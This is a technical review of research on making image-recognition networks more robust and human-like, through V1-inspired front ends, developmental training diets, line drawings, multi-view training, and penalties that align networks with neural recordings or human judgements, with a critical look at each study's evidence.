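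Without the noise, VOneNet's accuracy on attacked images fell by 30.6 points, leaving about 4 of the 35 points it had gained. But adding the noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's overall improvement. VOneNet kept more than half of its gain when it was trained with noise that was switched off during the attack. As well as confusing the attacker, the noise therefore leads the later layers to learn features that small disturbances don't change.

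Matching the exact statistics of V1 improved accuracy on corrupted images but not under adversarial attack. When Dapello and colleagues drew the filters from uniform distributions instead of those measured in V1, accuracy on corrupted images fell by 1.1 points, nearly all of VOneNet's small gain. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) repeated this comparison with a smaller network, smaller images and no noise. The measured distributions improved accuracy on corrupted images by about 8% relative to a standard network. With uniform distributions, accuracy was 8.7% lower than with the measured ones, so that version was no better than the standard network.

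These experiments suggest that realistic filters help with corrupted images. They don't show that matching V1 is necessary, because uniform sampling is only one alternative. It produces many small filters with fine stripes, which respond very strongly and are rare in V1. Any method that avoided such filters might work just as well.

### Stronger attacks and simpler substitutes

The attacks in the original tests were weak. Those that limited the change to each pixel allowed at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, retrained VOneNet and tested it against larger changes. They also tested EVNet, their extension of VOneNet, which adds a model of the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus before the V1 stage. The lateral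 geniculate nucleus relays signals from the eyes to V1.

| Largest change to a pixel | Standard ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

VOneNet averaged 26.1% and adversarial training 31.3% across all 12 attacks tested, so the near-tie in the original comparison depended partly on the choice of attacks.

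Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested a small VOneNet on CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes of up to 8/255, a common standard for that dataset. It classified 9.5% of the attacked images correctly, slightly below the 10% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. An adversarially trained network scored 31.5%.

They then replaced the V1 model with a wavelet scattering transform, a general mathematical method that breaks an image into waves of different widths and angles, and added noise of the same strength everywhere. This network scored 20.7% under attack and 56.3% on clean images, where VOneNet scored 58.7%. With more noise, it reached 24.8% under attack, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 46.1%. AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that is usually harder to resist, gave VOneNet a higher score of 27.6%, but the noise probably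 disrupted its search, so the lower figure is the safer estimate. The robustness doesn't depend on measurements from monkeys, though the general design of V1 may still be useful, since wavelets are also striped filters.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances* compares two modified versions of AlexNet. One uses VOneNet's model of V1, and the other smooths its activity each time it reduces the resolution, a standard precaution in signal processing. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a real photograph. If people can't recognise the metamer, the network responds in nearly the same way to two images that look completely different to people. Both modified networks resisted attacks about equally well, and better than ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised the smoothed network's metamers much more often than those of the network with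 the V1 model. Resistance to attack is therefore a poor guide to whether a network and a person ignore the same differences between images.

Results on shape are also mixed. Piper and colleagues found a shape bias score of 19% for the standard network, 32% for VOneNet and 49% for EVNet. EVNet was also more accurate than the standard network on one set of drawings (33.9% against 20.9%), but slightly less accurate on hand-drawn sketches (22.7% against 23.3%). Removing either EVNet's adaptation to overall brightness or one of its two types of retinal pathway raised its shape bias score much further, so a higher score doesn't mean that a network is closer to biology.

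Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, added the V1 model to a network trained on blurred images. This didn't significantly change the network's recognition of filtered images or its sensitivity to the overall arrangement of an object's parts, though they had expected both to improve.

Piper and colleagues also combined EVNet with PRIME, an ordinary method for altering training images. On corrupted images, PRIME alone raised a standard network's accuracy from 39.1% to 52.6%, and adding EVNet raised it only to 53.2%. Under attack, however, EVNet raised the accuracy of PRIME-trained networks from 14.3% to 30.7%. The model of early vision therefore adds robustness to attack that this kind of augmentation lacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by 4 points. The benefit depends on the rest of the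 network. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), the same three researchers found that the V1 stage improved accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 10.3% in front of a ResNet-18, but by only 2.8% in front of a VGG-16.

### Recurrent connections

Standard networks also lack feedback. In the ventral stream, signals travel sideways within an area and back from later areas to earlier ones. A recurrent network imitates this by using its own previous activity as part of its input:

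activity at step t = f(W × image + U × activity at step t − 1)

Here W and U are learned weights, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Running this for four steps gives the same result as a feedforward network with four layers that share their weights and each receive the image. For a fixed number of steps, a recurrent network therefore can't compute anything that a suitable feedforward network can't. Recurrence may still make some solutions easier to learn, and it needs fewer weights.

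The evidence that recurrence makes recognition more human-like is weak. Dapello and colleagues tested CORnet-S, a shallow recurrent network designed to resemble the ventral stream. Their stronger attacks reduced its accuracy nearly to chance, as they did for ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The V1 stage helped all three networks. Contour integration did not require recurrence, and the recurrent networks in Kar's experiments didn't reproduce the motion illusion.

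Evidence on whether recurrence helps networks predict neural responses is mixed. A recurrent network was at the peak of Linsley and colleagues' Brain-Score curve, but the type of recurrence, or the task that requires it, may matter. In a poster listed in the programme for the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* (2026) session, Ezgi Fide reports that task-driven recurrent demands reduce networks' alignment with primate IT.

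### Training that starts with an infant's eyesight

Instead of changing the architecture, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the order and quality of the training images. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to alter the images a network sees during training. Their developmental visual diet (DVD) changes three properties:

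- **Sharpness.** The images start out blurred. An eyesight of 20/600 corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of 9 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. At 20/20, normal adult eyesight, it is 0.3 pixels.
- **Contrast.** A program breaks each image into waves and removes the weak ones. The cut-off falls as the simulated child grows older.
- **Colour.** Each image is a mixture of a grey version and the full-colour original, and the share of colour grows with age.

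The rule for contrast removes every wave whose power is below

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

where P is the power of the strongest wave in the image, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how severe the loss is at birth and how quickly it fades. With β = 0.0001 and C = 0, the network loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power.

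The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings on a small dataset and chose three. DVD-S favours shape, DVD-P favours accuracy, and DVD-B is a compromise between them. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and ran the final tests of all the networks on ordinary sharp images.

| Training | Simulated months per pass through the data | Shape bias score | Accuracy on ecoset |
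|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.83 | about 58.7% |
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.90 | below 63.0% |

DVD-P more than doubled the shape bias score and raised accuracy by 2 points, though the accuracy gain comes from one training run of each network and may be due to chance. DVD-S reached the range of human scores, from 0.88 for young children to about 0.96 for adults. But the researchers had chosen its settings partly because they gave a human-like score on the small dataset, so this is not an independent success. More convincingly, the same settings raised the score on ImageNet without further tuning, and the DVD-B settings did so in eight other architectures and in networks trained without labels.

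#### Is it development or augmentation?

The standard network also trained on randomly blurred, grey and brightened images, so such ordinary augmentation doesn't explain the difference. Lu and colleagues also trained a network with the same levels of blur, contrast and colour as DVD-B, but in shuffled order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in chronological order had a consistently higher shape bias score, averaged over three runs, so the order contributes to the effect. They also cite work by Sheybani and colleagues in which the order of training on videos from infants' point of view mattered too.

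This control doesn't show that the order has to follow human development, since any schedule from degraded to clear images might work as well. Neither replacing the sharp contrast cut-off with a gradual one nor letting sensitivity vary between coarse and fine patterns, as it does in infants, changed the results much. The method is therefore reliable, but its success doesn't seem to depend on the finer details of infant eyesight.

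Lu and colleagues point out that their network developed a strong shape bias by a simulated age of 20 months, close to the age when children do. This agreement means little, because they chose how many months each pass through the data represents. They also describe the visual diet as only an approximation of what infants see.

In networks trained with only some of the three changes, contrast had a much larger effect than blur, which earlier researchers had mostly studied.

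| Changes during training | Shape bias score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Blur, contrast and colour | 0.85 |

Each score comes from a single run, but the gap between blur and contrast is large. Blur removes fine detail, whether strong or weak, while the contrast rule removes weak waves of every width. Lu and colleagues argue that weak waves carry mostly texture and strong ones carry the object's overall structure. Their explanation fits Yoshihara and colleagues' disappointing results with blurred images.

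Children born with cataracts provide some human evidence that early vision has lasting effects. Lu and colleagues cite a finding that such children can continue to have trouble recognising configurations after surgery, and suggest that the children missed part of the usual gradual development. But the children also lacked normal vision before surgery, so their difficulties can't show that blurred or low-contrast vision helps.

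#### Shapes hidden in scenes

A better test of the diet uses pictures in which the elements of a scene form a larger shape, such as buildings arranged to look like a cat. IllusionBench contains 6,874 such pictures, with 16 shapes in 11 kinds of scene. The table shows how often each model named the shape. The DVD networks in this comparison are also ResNet-50s.

| Model | Shape named correctly |
|---|---|
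| ResNet-50, standard training | 8.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50, stylised images | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-P | 16.4% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-S | 36.2% |

The network trained on stylised images did poorly despite its high shape bias score, so DVD-S has gained something that the cue-conflict images don't measure. DVD-S also named the scene in only 20% of pictures, compared with about 60% for other models. DVD-P, which kept its accuracy on ordinary photographs, did no better than ViT-L.

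Even the result for DVD-S may not mean that it recognises how parts fit together. Large hidden shapes are often easier to see when a picture is blurred, so a network trained extensively on degraded pictures may have an advantage on this test. Lu and colleagues didn't use visual anagrams, which would have tested more directly whether the network recognises how parts fit together.

The comparison with large multimodal models is also dated and somewhat unfair. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 perform. Lu and colleagues write that they told these models to look for the shape, but the prompt in their methods is only an instruction to give one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so a model that named the scene had followed it.

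The diet also improved robustness. At high levels of damage, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the standard network on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on low-quality images, such as pixelated ones. Under one of the main gradient-based attacks, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the standard network. But that attack changed each pixel by at most 0.001, about the same as the weakest attack on VOneNet. Adversarial training still protected better against such attacks, though it took 4.6 times as long as the diet and helped less with random noise.

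### Degraded photographs and line drawings

Other training methods remove detail without imitating a child's eyesight so closely. *Better Models Through Worse Images*, a poster Connor Parde presented at the same meeting as Fide, reports that training on degraded images helps align convolutional networks with people. The session programme also lists Lu and colleagues' work on their training diet. If simple degradation produces the same benefits, training doesn't need to follow the timetable of human development. The shuffled control suggests that the order of training contributes to shape bias, but it can't show whether order matters equally for other kinds of agreement with people.

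Line drawings remove colour and texture but keep the main contours. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) used a program to turn photographs from STL-10, a ten-class dataset, into line drawings. They trained a ResNet-18 first on the drawings and then on the original photographs.

| Order of training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 68.8% | 16.7% |
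| Drawings only | 10.7% | 62.6% |
| Drawings, then photographs | 73.6% | 29.5% |
| Photographs, then drawings | 13.4% | 66.9% |

Training on drawings first improved accuracy on photographs by almost 5 points. The network also matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 70% of the data. But it lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings once it trained on photographs. It had kept some useful features from the first stage but no longer recognised objects well from their contours alone.

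To check whether any change of style would help, the researchers replaced the drawings with photographs rendered in the styles of Matisse, Mondrian and Picasso. Training on these first also improved accuracy on photographs, but less than training on drawings did. So part of the benefit comes from training on an altered copy of the dataset first, and part seems specific to drawings. On ImageNet, with a different network, drawings raised accuracy by only about 1 point, from 67.9% to 68.8%. That network trained for 32 passes through the drawings before 64 passes through the photographs, so the extra training could account for some of the gain.

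Line drawings aren't part of an infant's normal experience, and Li, Liu and Lee justify their method partly with studies of how artists learn to see. If drawings and low-contrast photographs help for the same reason, it is probably that both remove texture early in training, which doesn't require a model of human development.

### Several views of the same scene

Infants also move around and see the same objects from many sides, whereas ImageNet mostly shows a different object in each photograph. Bonnen and colleagues studied networks that learned from sets of images taken at different places in the same scene. The most successful, VGGT, is a transformer that predicts how far away each point is and where the camera was for each image. These signals roughly correspond to depth perception and the sense of one's own movement.

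In the test, people and networks had to pick the odd one out of three images, two showing the same object from different angles and one showing a different object. The objects ranged from chairs to abstract shapes without names. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials. VGGT received no training on the task. The researchers instead used the confidence scores for its depth estimates.

During training, the main part of the loss for one point is c × e − α ln c, where e is the error in depth, c is the network's confidence and α is a constant. High confidence increases the loss when the error is large, but low confidence also increases it through the second term. The loss is lowest when c = α/e, so the network learns to output lower confidence where its errors are likely to be larger. VGGT's confidence should therefore be higher for a pair of images that show the same object, because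 it can match their points. The researchers ran every pair through the network and chose the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence.

| Observer | Accuracy, where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect |
|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% |
| People | 78.9% |
| DINOv2, a network trained on single images | 28.5% |

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant. VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people found difficult. People were right 63% of the time when VGGT was least confident and 92.5% of the time when it was most confident.

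People also took longer on trials that VGGT solved in its later layers, with average times ranging from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. The correlation was 0.80, but this was between averages over groups of trials. With confidence held constant, the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. As bonnen and colleagues acknowledge, people and VGGT may both need more processing for harder trials without solving them the same way. People move their eyes between the pictures, while VGGT processes them in a single pass.

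This result doesn't depend on cue-conflict images, and ordinary augmentation probably doesn't explain it. But it doesn't show that infant-like experience is enough. All four multi-view networks learned from several views of a scene, but only VGGT reached human accuracy. Its training included correct depth values, which are more explicit than anything a child receives from two eyes. It also included camera positions on a shared map of the scene, whereas a child has a sense of self-motion. VGGT also processed images with DINOv2 first, so it started with features learned from a very large collection of single pictures.

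VGGT and DINOv2 differ in more than visual experience. DINOv2 processed each image separately, and the researchers compared the resulting features. VGGT processed two images together and had learned to match points between them, which is close to what the test requires. Its success is strong evidence that training on several views can produce human-level matching of three-dimensional shapes. But naming an object is a different task, and VGGT's results don't show whether a network trained this way would still rely on texture or background to name objects.

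## Does training on human judgements or brain recordings narrow the gap?

VOneNet and the developmental diet each copy one feature of biology and leave the network to learn the rest. A more direct approach is to measure how people or animals respond to images, then penalise the network for responding differently. Most methods of this kind minimise

total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch with biological data

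The task loss is usually the cross-entropy on labelled images. The mismatch measures how poorly the network matches recordings of neurons, the parts of a picture that people marked, or people's judgements of which objects are alike.

λ sets how much the mismatch counts relative to the task loss. In an invented example, one solution has a task loss of 0.20 and a mismatch of 0.50, and another has a task loss of 0.30 and a mismatch of 0.10. Their totals are equal at λ = 0.25. Training favours the more accurate solution below that value and the one closer to the human or brain data above it. Researchers hope to find a third solution that is better on both measures, and one may exist.

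### Recordings from V1

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 grey ImageNet photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. They didn't make the network reproduce individual neurons. For each pair of images, they measured how similar the two patterns of neural activity were, on a scale from −1 to 1, and made the network's own patterns similar to the same degree. The mismatch for one pair is

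[arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

where S is the similarity. The function arctanh stretches the ends of the scale, so confusing 0.90 with 0.95 costs about 50 times as much as confusing 0.10 with 0.15. Single recordings were noisy, partly because the mice ran and moved their eyes. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses and computed the target similarities from its predictions.

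They trained a ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures with this penalty. At the highest noise level, it classified about 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary ResNet-18, and it lost little accuracy on clean pictures. Raising λ made the network more robust to noise. As controls, they used shuffled similarities and similarities from a layer of VGG-19. Both helped with noise, but less than the mouse data did.

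The table shows the median size of the smallest adversarial change that causes an error, so higher numbers are better.

| Target similarities | Largest change to any pixel | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| VGG-19 layer | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

At least half of the improvement on each measure also appeared with the shuffled data. The improvement is also small. All the figures in the first column are below 1/255 (0.0039), the limit in the weak attacks on VOneNet, whereas an adversarially trained network reached 0.029.

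Shuffling is also a weak control, because it destroys every regularity in the similarities, including those unrelated to brains. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the mouse similarities correlated at 0.83 with the images' pixel similarities. They replaced the mouse data with a rule that sets the target to 1 if the pixel similarity of two images is above 0.8, −1 if it is below −0.8, and 0 otherwise.

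Networks trained with this rule were about as robust as those trained on mouse data, both to noise and to an attack that searches for the smallest harmful change. Both failed against another attack, SimBA. Attias and colleagues found that their rule made networks rely more on low frequencies and protected them mainly against high-frequency changes. The benefit of the mouse recordings therefore doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to the brain, although V1 may contain useful information that these tests didn't detect.

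Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used macaques, which are more closely related to humans than mice are. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed about 24,000 images. They then trained a VGG-19 to classify small grey photographs into 200 classes and to use one of its middle layers to predict the neurons' responses. As in the mouse study, the target responses came from a network trained on the recordings, and the mismatch was the squared error between the predictions and these targets.

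Instead of choosing λ by hand, they let training adjust it. Their loss is

task loss / a² + mismatch / (2b²) + ln a + ln b

where a and b are learned along with the network's weights. For a given task loss and mismatch, the total is lowest when a² is twice the task loss and b² equals the mismatch. Each of the first two terms is then exactly one half, so neither can dominate. In effect, λ equals the task loss divided by the mismatch.

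The network became more robust to 9 of 14 kinds of image damage, none of which it had seen in training. It improved on noise, blur and digital damage such as pixelation, but not on weather effects such as fog. Shuffling the neural responses across images removed the benefit. Safarani and colleagues also found that a shift towards low frequencies could explain only part of what the network's middle layer responded to. This is better evidence for the value of neural data than the mouse study provides, but a target computed from pixels would be a stricter control here too.

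Neither study gives much reason to expect fewer shortcuts. V1 neurons respond to edges everywhere in the image, so they represent the water as faithfully as the bird. In the mouse study, the penalty usually ended up acting on a single early layer. In the macaque study, it acted on the layers up to the middle of the network, so in both cases the later layers could still use the water to classify the image.

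### From V1 to IT

IT is a more promising target because its neurons respond to whole objects. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* cites a 2022 study by Dapello, Kar and colleagues that aligned networks with macaque IT. According to the study's title, this "improves Model-to-Human behavioral alignment and adversarial robustness".

Making a network more robust doesn't necessarily make it more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. They were no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks were, although adversarial training had made them much less similar to ordinary networks. This seems to conflict with the finding that adversarially trained networks are better at controlling IT neurons,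 but the measures differ. Controlling a neuron depends on how it responds to particular changes in an image, whereas this study compared task-relevant representations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states a similar conclusion about human behaviour in its title.

Training on recordings from IT may also add less robustness than researchers have assumed. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) measured how sensitive individual sites in macaque IT are to small image changes chosen to disturb their responses. Its title suggests that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as these sites. If so, the robustness of primate vision must come partly from how the brain combines many neurons, and training a network to copy their responses one by one might not transfer it.

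### Maps of the parts people use

People can say something that neurons can't: which part of the picture matters. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the regions that ClickMe players had marked on 196,499 ImageNet pictures. Their method, the neural harmonizer, computes the mismatch as follows:

1. It computes an attribution map for the network, as in the ClickMe comparison.
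2. It blurs and shrinks both this map and the human map several times, so that they can be compared at coarse and fine scales.
3. It rescales every map to the same average and spread, and sets values below the average to zero, so that only the important regions count.
4. It adds up the distances between the network's maps and the human maps over all scales.

For pictures without a human map, only the ordinary classification loss applies.

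The researchers harmonised four networks. In a vision transformer, agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, where 100% is the agreement between groups of people. The best of 84 ordinary networks reached 38%. The transformer's ImageNet accuracy also rose by about 4%. Harmonising made EfficientNetB0 much more human-like too, but hardly improved its accuracy.

Training rewarded agreement with the maps, so a high score on new pictures from the same game is expected. Part of the gain could also come from simply learning to favour the centre of the picture. The average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre, agreed with individual maps better than half of the 84 ordinary networks did. Training a network on this average map alone would show how much of the gain comes from favouring the centre.

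The network's maps show only how its output responds to tiny changes in the pixels, so they can also miss a shortcut. Suppose a network's evidence for "waterbird" is o + tanh(5b), where o is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and b is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. For a waterbird on water, a tiny change in b alters the evidence only 0.0009 times as much as the same change in o, because tanh is almost flat there. The map would therefore highlight the bird and not the water, even though replacing the water with land would lower the evidence by about 2, the same as replacing the waterbird with a landbird.

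Fel and colleagues did run a test that doesn't depend on such maps. They showed 199 people pictures in which only some of the most important pixels were visible, against a scrambled background, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. As more of the object appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed to see more of the object. No one had trained the harmonised network to do this. Since the real background was missing, the result suggests that it had learned to get more from the object itself. However, the researchers scaled the accuracies before comparing them, so the test measures how quickly accuracy improves rather than how high it is.

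Linsley and colleagues also report that harmonised networks predicted IT responses significantly better, even though their training included no neural data. This is some evidence that harmonisation changes more than the maps.

### Judgements of which objects are alike

In an odd-one-out test, people see three pictures and choose the one that fits least well with the others. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started from 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people. The choices covered only 1,854 pictures, so they used them to train a teacher that could judge other pictures:

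1. They took a large SigLIP model and fitted a linear transformation of its features to the human choices. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the limit set by disagreement among people is about 66.7%.
2. They used the transformed features to sort the ImageNet pictures into clusters, and drew ten million sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
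3. They fine-tuned other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each set.

The teacher converts the similarity of each pair into a probability that the pair belongs together. If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 to a car, the probability that the cat and dog belong together is e²/(e² + 1 + 1) = 0.79. A student that assigns each of the three pairs a probability of 1/3 has a mismatch of 0.43, and one that assigns the same probabilities as the teacher has a mismatch of 0.

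Unlike the common form, the loss for this method, called AligNet, has no classification term. It is the mismatch plus λ times the squared distance between the network's current and original weights. A larger λ preserves more of what the network had already learned but allows less alignment.

The researchers tested the networks on new choices by 473 people at three levels of abstraction. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

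| Pictures to compare | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were for pictures from different categories. For these pictures, the networks matched the majority more often than a typical person did. This can happen because a majority vote averages out individual quirks. Before training, one transformer represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it represented them more like other animals.

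In a control experiment, the researchers skipped the first step, so the students copied a teacher that had not been aligned with human judgements. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B still improved from 34.9% to 47.5% on the original odd-one-out pictures, compared with 60.5% when the teacher was aligned. About half of its gain therefore came from copying a stronger model. DINOv2 fell slightly with the unaligned teacher, from 51.2% to 49.5%, but rose to 62.1% with the aligned one, so its improvement depended on the human judgements.

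Some networks hardly needed retraining. Linearly transforming a smaller SigLIP model's frozen features raised its agreement from 43.2% to 61.5%, and full fine-tuning added only one more percentage point. As with last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, the features already contained the necessary information. The same transformation brought the ImageNet-trained ViT-B only to 45.5%.

AligNet also improved performance on tests that don't involve human judgements:

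- When the networks had only one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset.
- On BREEDS, which tests networks on different kinds of object within a class from those in training, all the networks improved.
- On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

These are out-of-distribution tests, and some of the errors models make on them probably come from shortcuts. But an ImageNet-trained student that copies SigLIP can also benefit from SigLIP's much larger training set. The gain from human judgements is therefore the difference between a student taught by the aligned teacher and one taught by the unaligned teacher. If the unaligned teacher also helps, this gain is smaller than the student's total improvement from fine-tuning.

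Odd-one-out choices mainly reflect what people know about objects, and much less how they recognise them. Someone who recognised a lizard by its outline and someone who recognised it by its skin would both group it with the other animals. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) reduced people's choices to 68 dimensions and those of VGG-16 to 70. Raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as whether something is food. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as round or green, or a mixture of the two.

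### Changing the objective without biological data

A rival approach changes the task loss instead of adding a biological term. It trains a network to learn which images are likely (a generative model) rather than only to predict the label from the image (a discriminative model). Generative models have scored well on some comparisons with people, but they usually also differ from discriminative models in architecture, size and training data.

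*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) varied only the objective, by using one network both to classify images and to represent how likely they are. A classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels and scores of 3 and 1, the first label has a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. Adding 2 to both scores leaves this probability unchanged, so an ordinary classifier doesn't use the overall level of the scores. In this network, the level represents how likely the image is, and adding 2 to every score makes the image e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely.

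The researchers trained 11 versions with a mixing setting α, from purely discriminative (α = 0) to purely generative (α = 1), and compared each with people on six tests. On every test, the version closest to people was a mixture, with the best α ranging from 0.3 for agreement with ClickMe maps to 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. The best mixtures had a shape bias score close to 70%. They also made more human-like errors on altered images than either extreme did, though fewer than large image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

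Adding some generative training to a classifier made it more human-like on every test. The failure of the purely generative extreme is less informative, because that version never learns the labels and so starts at a disadvantage on any test that depends on naming objects. The shape bias score kept rising with α, but the researchers left the extreme out of one analysis of shape bias because its scores were unreliable.

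Chang Ortega and colleagues argue that a model can predict a label from texture alone, whereas an image must be coherent as a whole to be likely. They also cite a 2026 study by Wolff and colleagues, in which removing high frequencies from a classifier's input reproduced part of the apparent advantage of generative models. A preference for low frequencies may therefore explain some of the gains from generative training as well as those from mouse V1. This approach needs no human data for training, but a designer would need some to choose α, since the best value differs from test to test.

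### From similarity to fewer shortcuts

A network that resembles people more closely does not necessarily rely less on shortcuts, for the same reason as in the stars and moons example. Suppose people judge birds only by their kind, and we compare their judgements with those of two networks, one that uses the bird and one that uses the background.

| Pair of pictures | People | Bird network | Background network |
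|---|---|---|---|
| Two waterbirds, both on water | Alike | Alike | Alike |
| Waterbird on water, landbird on land | Different | Different | Different |
| Waterbird on water, waterbird on land | Alike | Alike | Different |
| Waterbird on land, landbird on land | Different | Different | Alike |

If the training pictures contain only the first two kinds of pair, the mismatch is zero for both networks, and no value of λ can separate them. Human judgements and IT recordings can expose the shortcut only with pictures in which the background doesn't match the bird. ClickMe maps avoid part of this problem because they mark the bird even when the background matches it. But they can't show whether the network should use the bird's shape or its feathers, because both are in the same place.

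The choice of pictures therefore matters at least as much as the number of judgements or neurons. The collections are also small compared with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures.

| Study | Biological data | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Brendel and colleagues | Mouse V1, 5,000 pictures | Robustness to noise and attacks |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458 macaque V1 neurons, 24,000 pictures | Robustness to 9 of 14 kinds of damage |
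| Fel and colleagues | Marked regions on 196,499 pictures | Accuracy, agreement on important regions, use of partly visible objects |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | 4.7 million choices about 1,854 pictures | Similarity judgements, learning from one example, o.o.d. accuracy |

None of these studies reports worst-group accuracy on a known shortcut among its main results. A network can resist noise and adversarial changes and still label an empty bird feeder as a hummingbird, so tests of that resistance don't measure reliance on shortcuts. The tests with partly visible objects come closest to directly testing reliance on the background. Running harmonised and AligNet networks on Waterbirds, UrbanCars or the bird feeder photographs would take little compute and would show whether they do better than networks repaired with group labels.

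Matching people perfectly would sometimes be a mistake. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgement has flaws and contradictions that a technical system shouldn't necessarily copy, and Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a human-like model can reproduce people's biases and overconfidence. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar strategies of accurate networks may be highly valuable in biomedical image analysis, where the aim is to find disease rather than explain how people see.

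In the invented example at the start, the more accurate solution might have a lower task loss because it uses a real sign of disease that doctors overlook. Any λ above 0.25 would then train the network to ignore that sign. If radiologists marked the important regions of chest X-rays, their maps would leave out the hospital's metal token, which the network should ignore, but also any sign of disease that no radiologist has noticed. The mismatch term penalises the network in the same way for relying on either.
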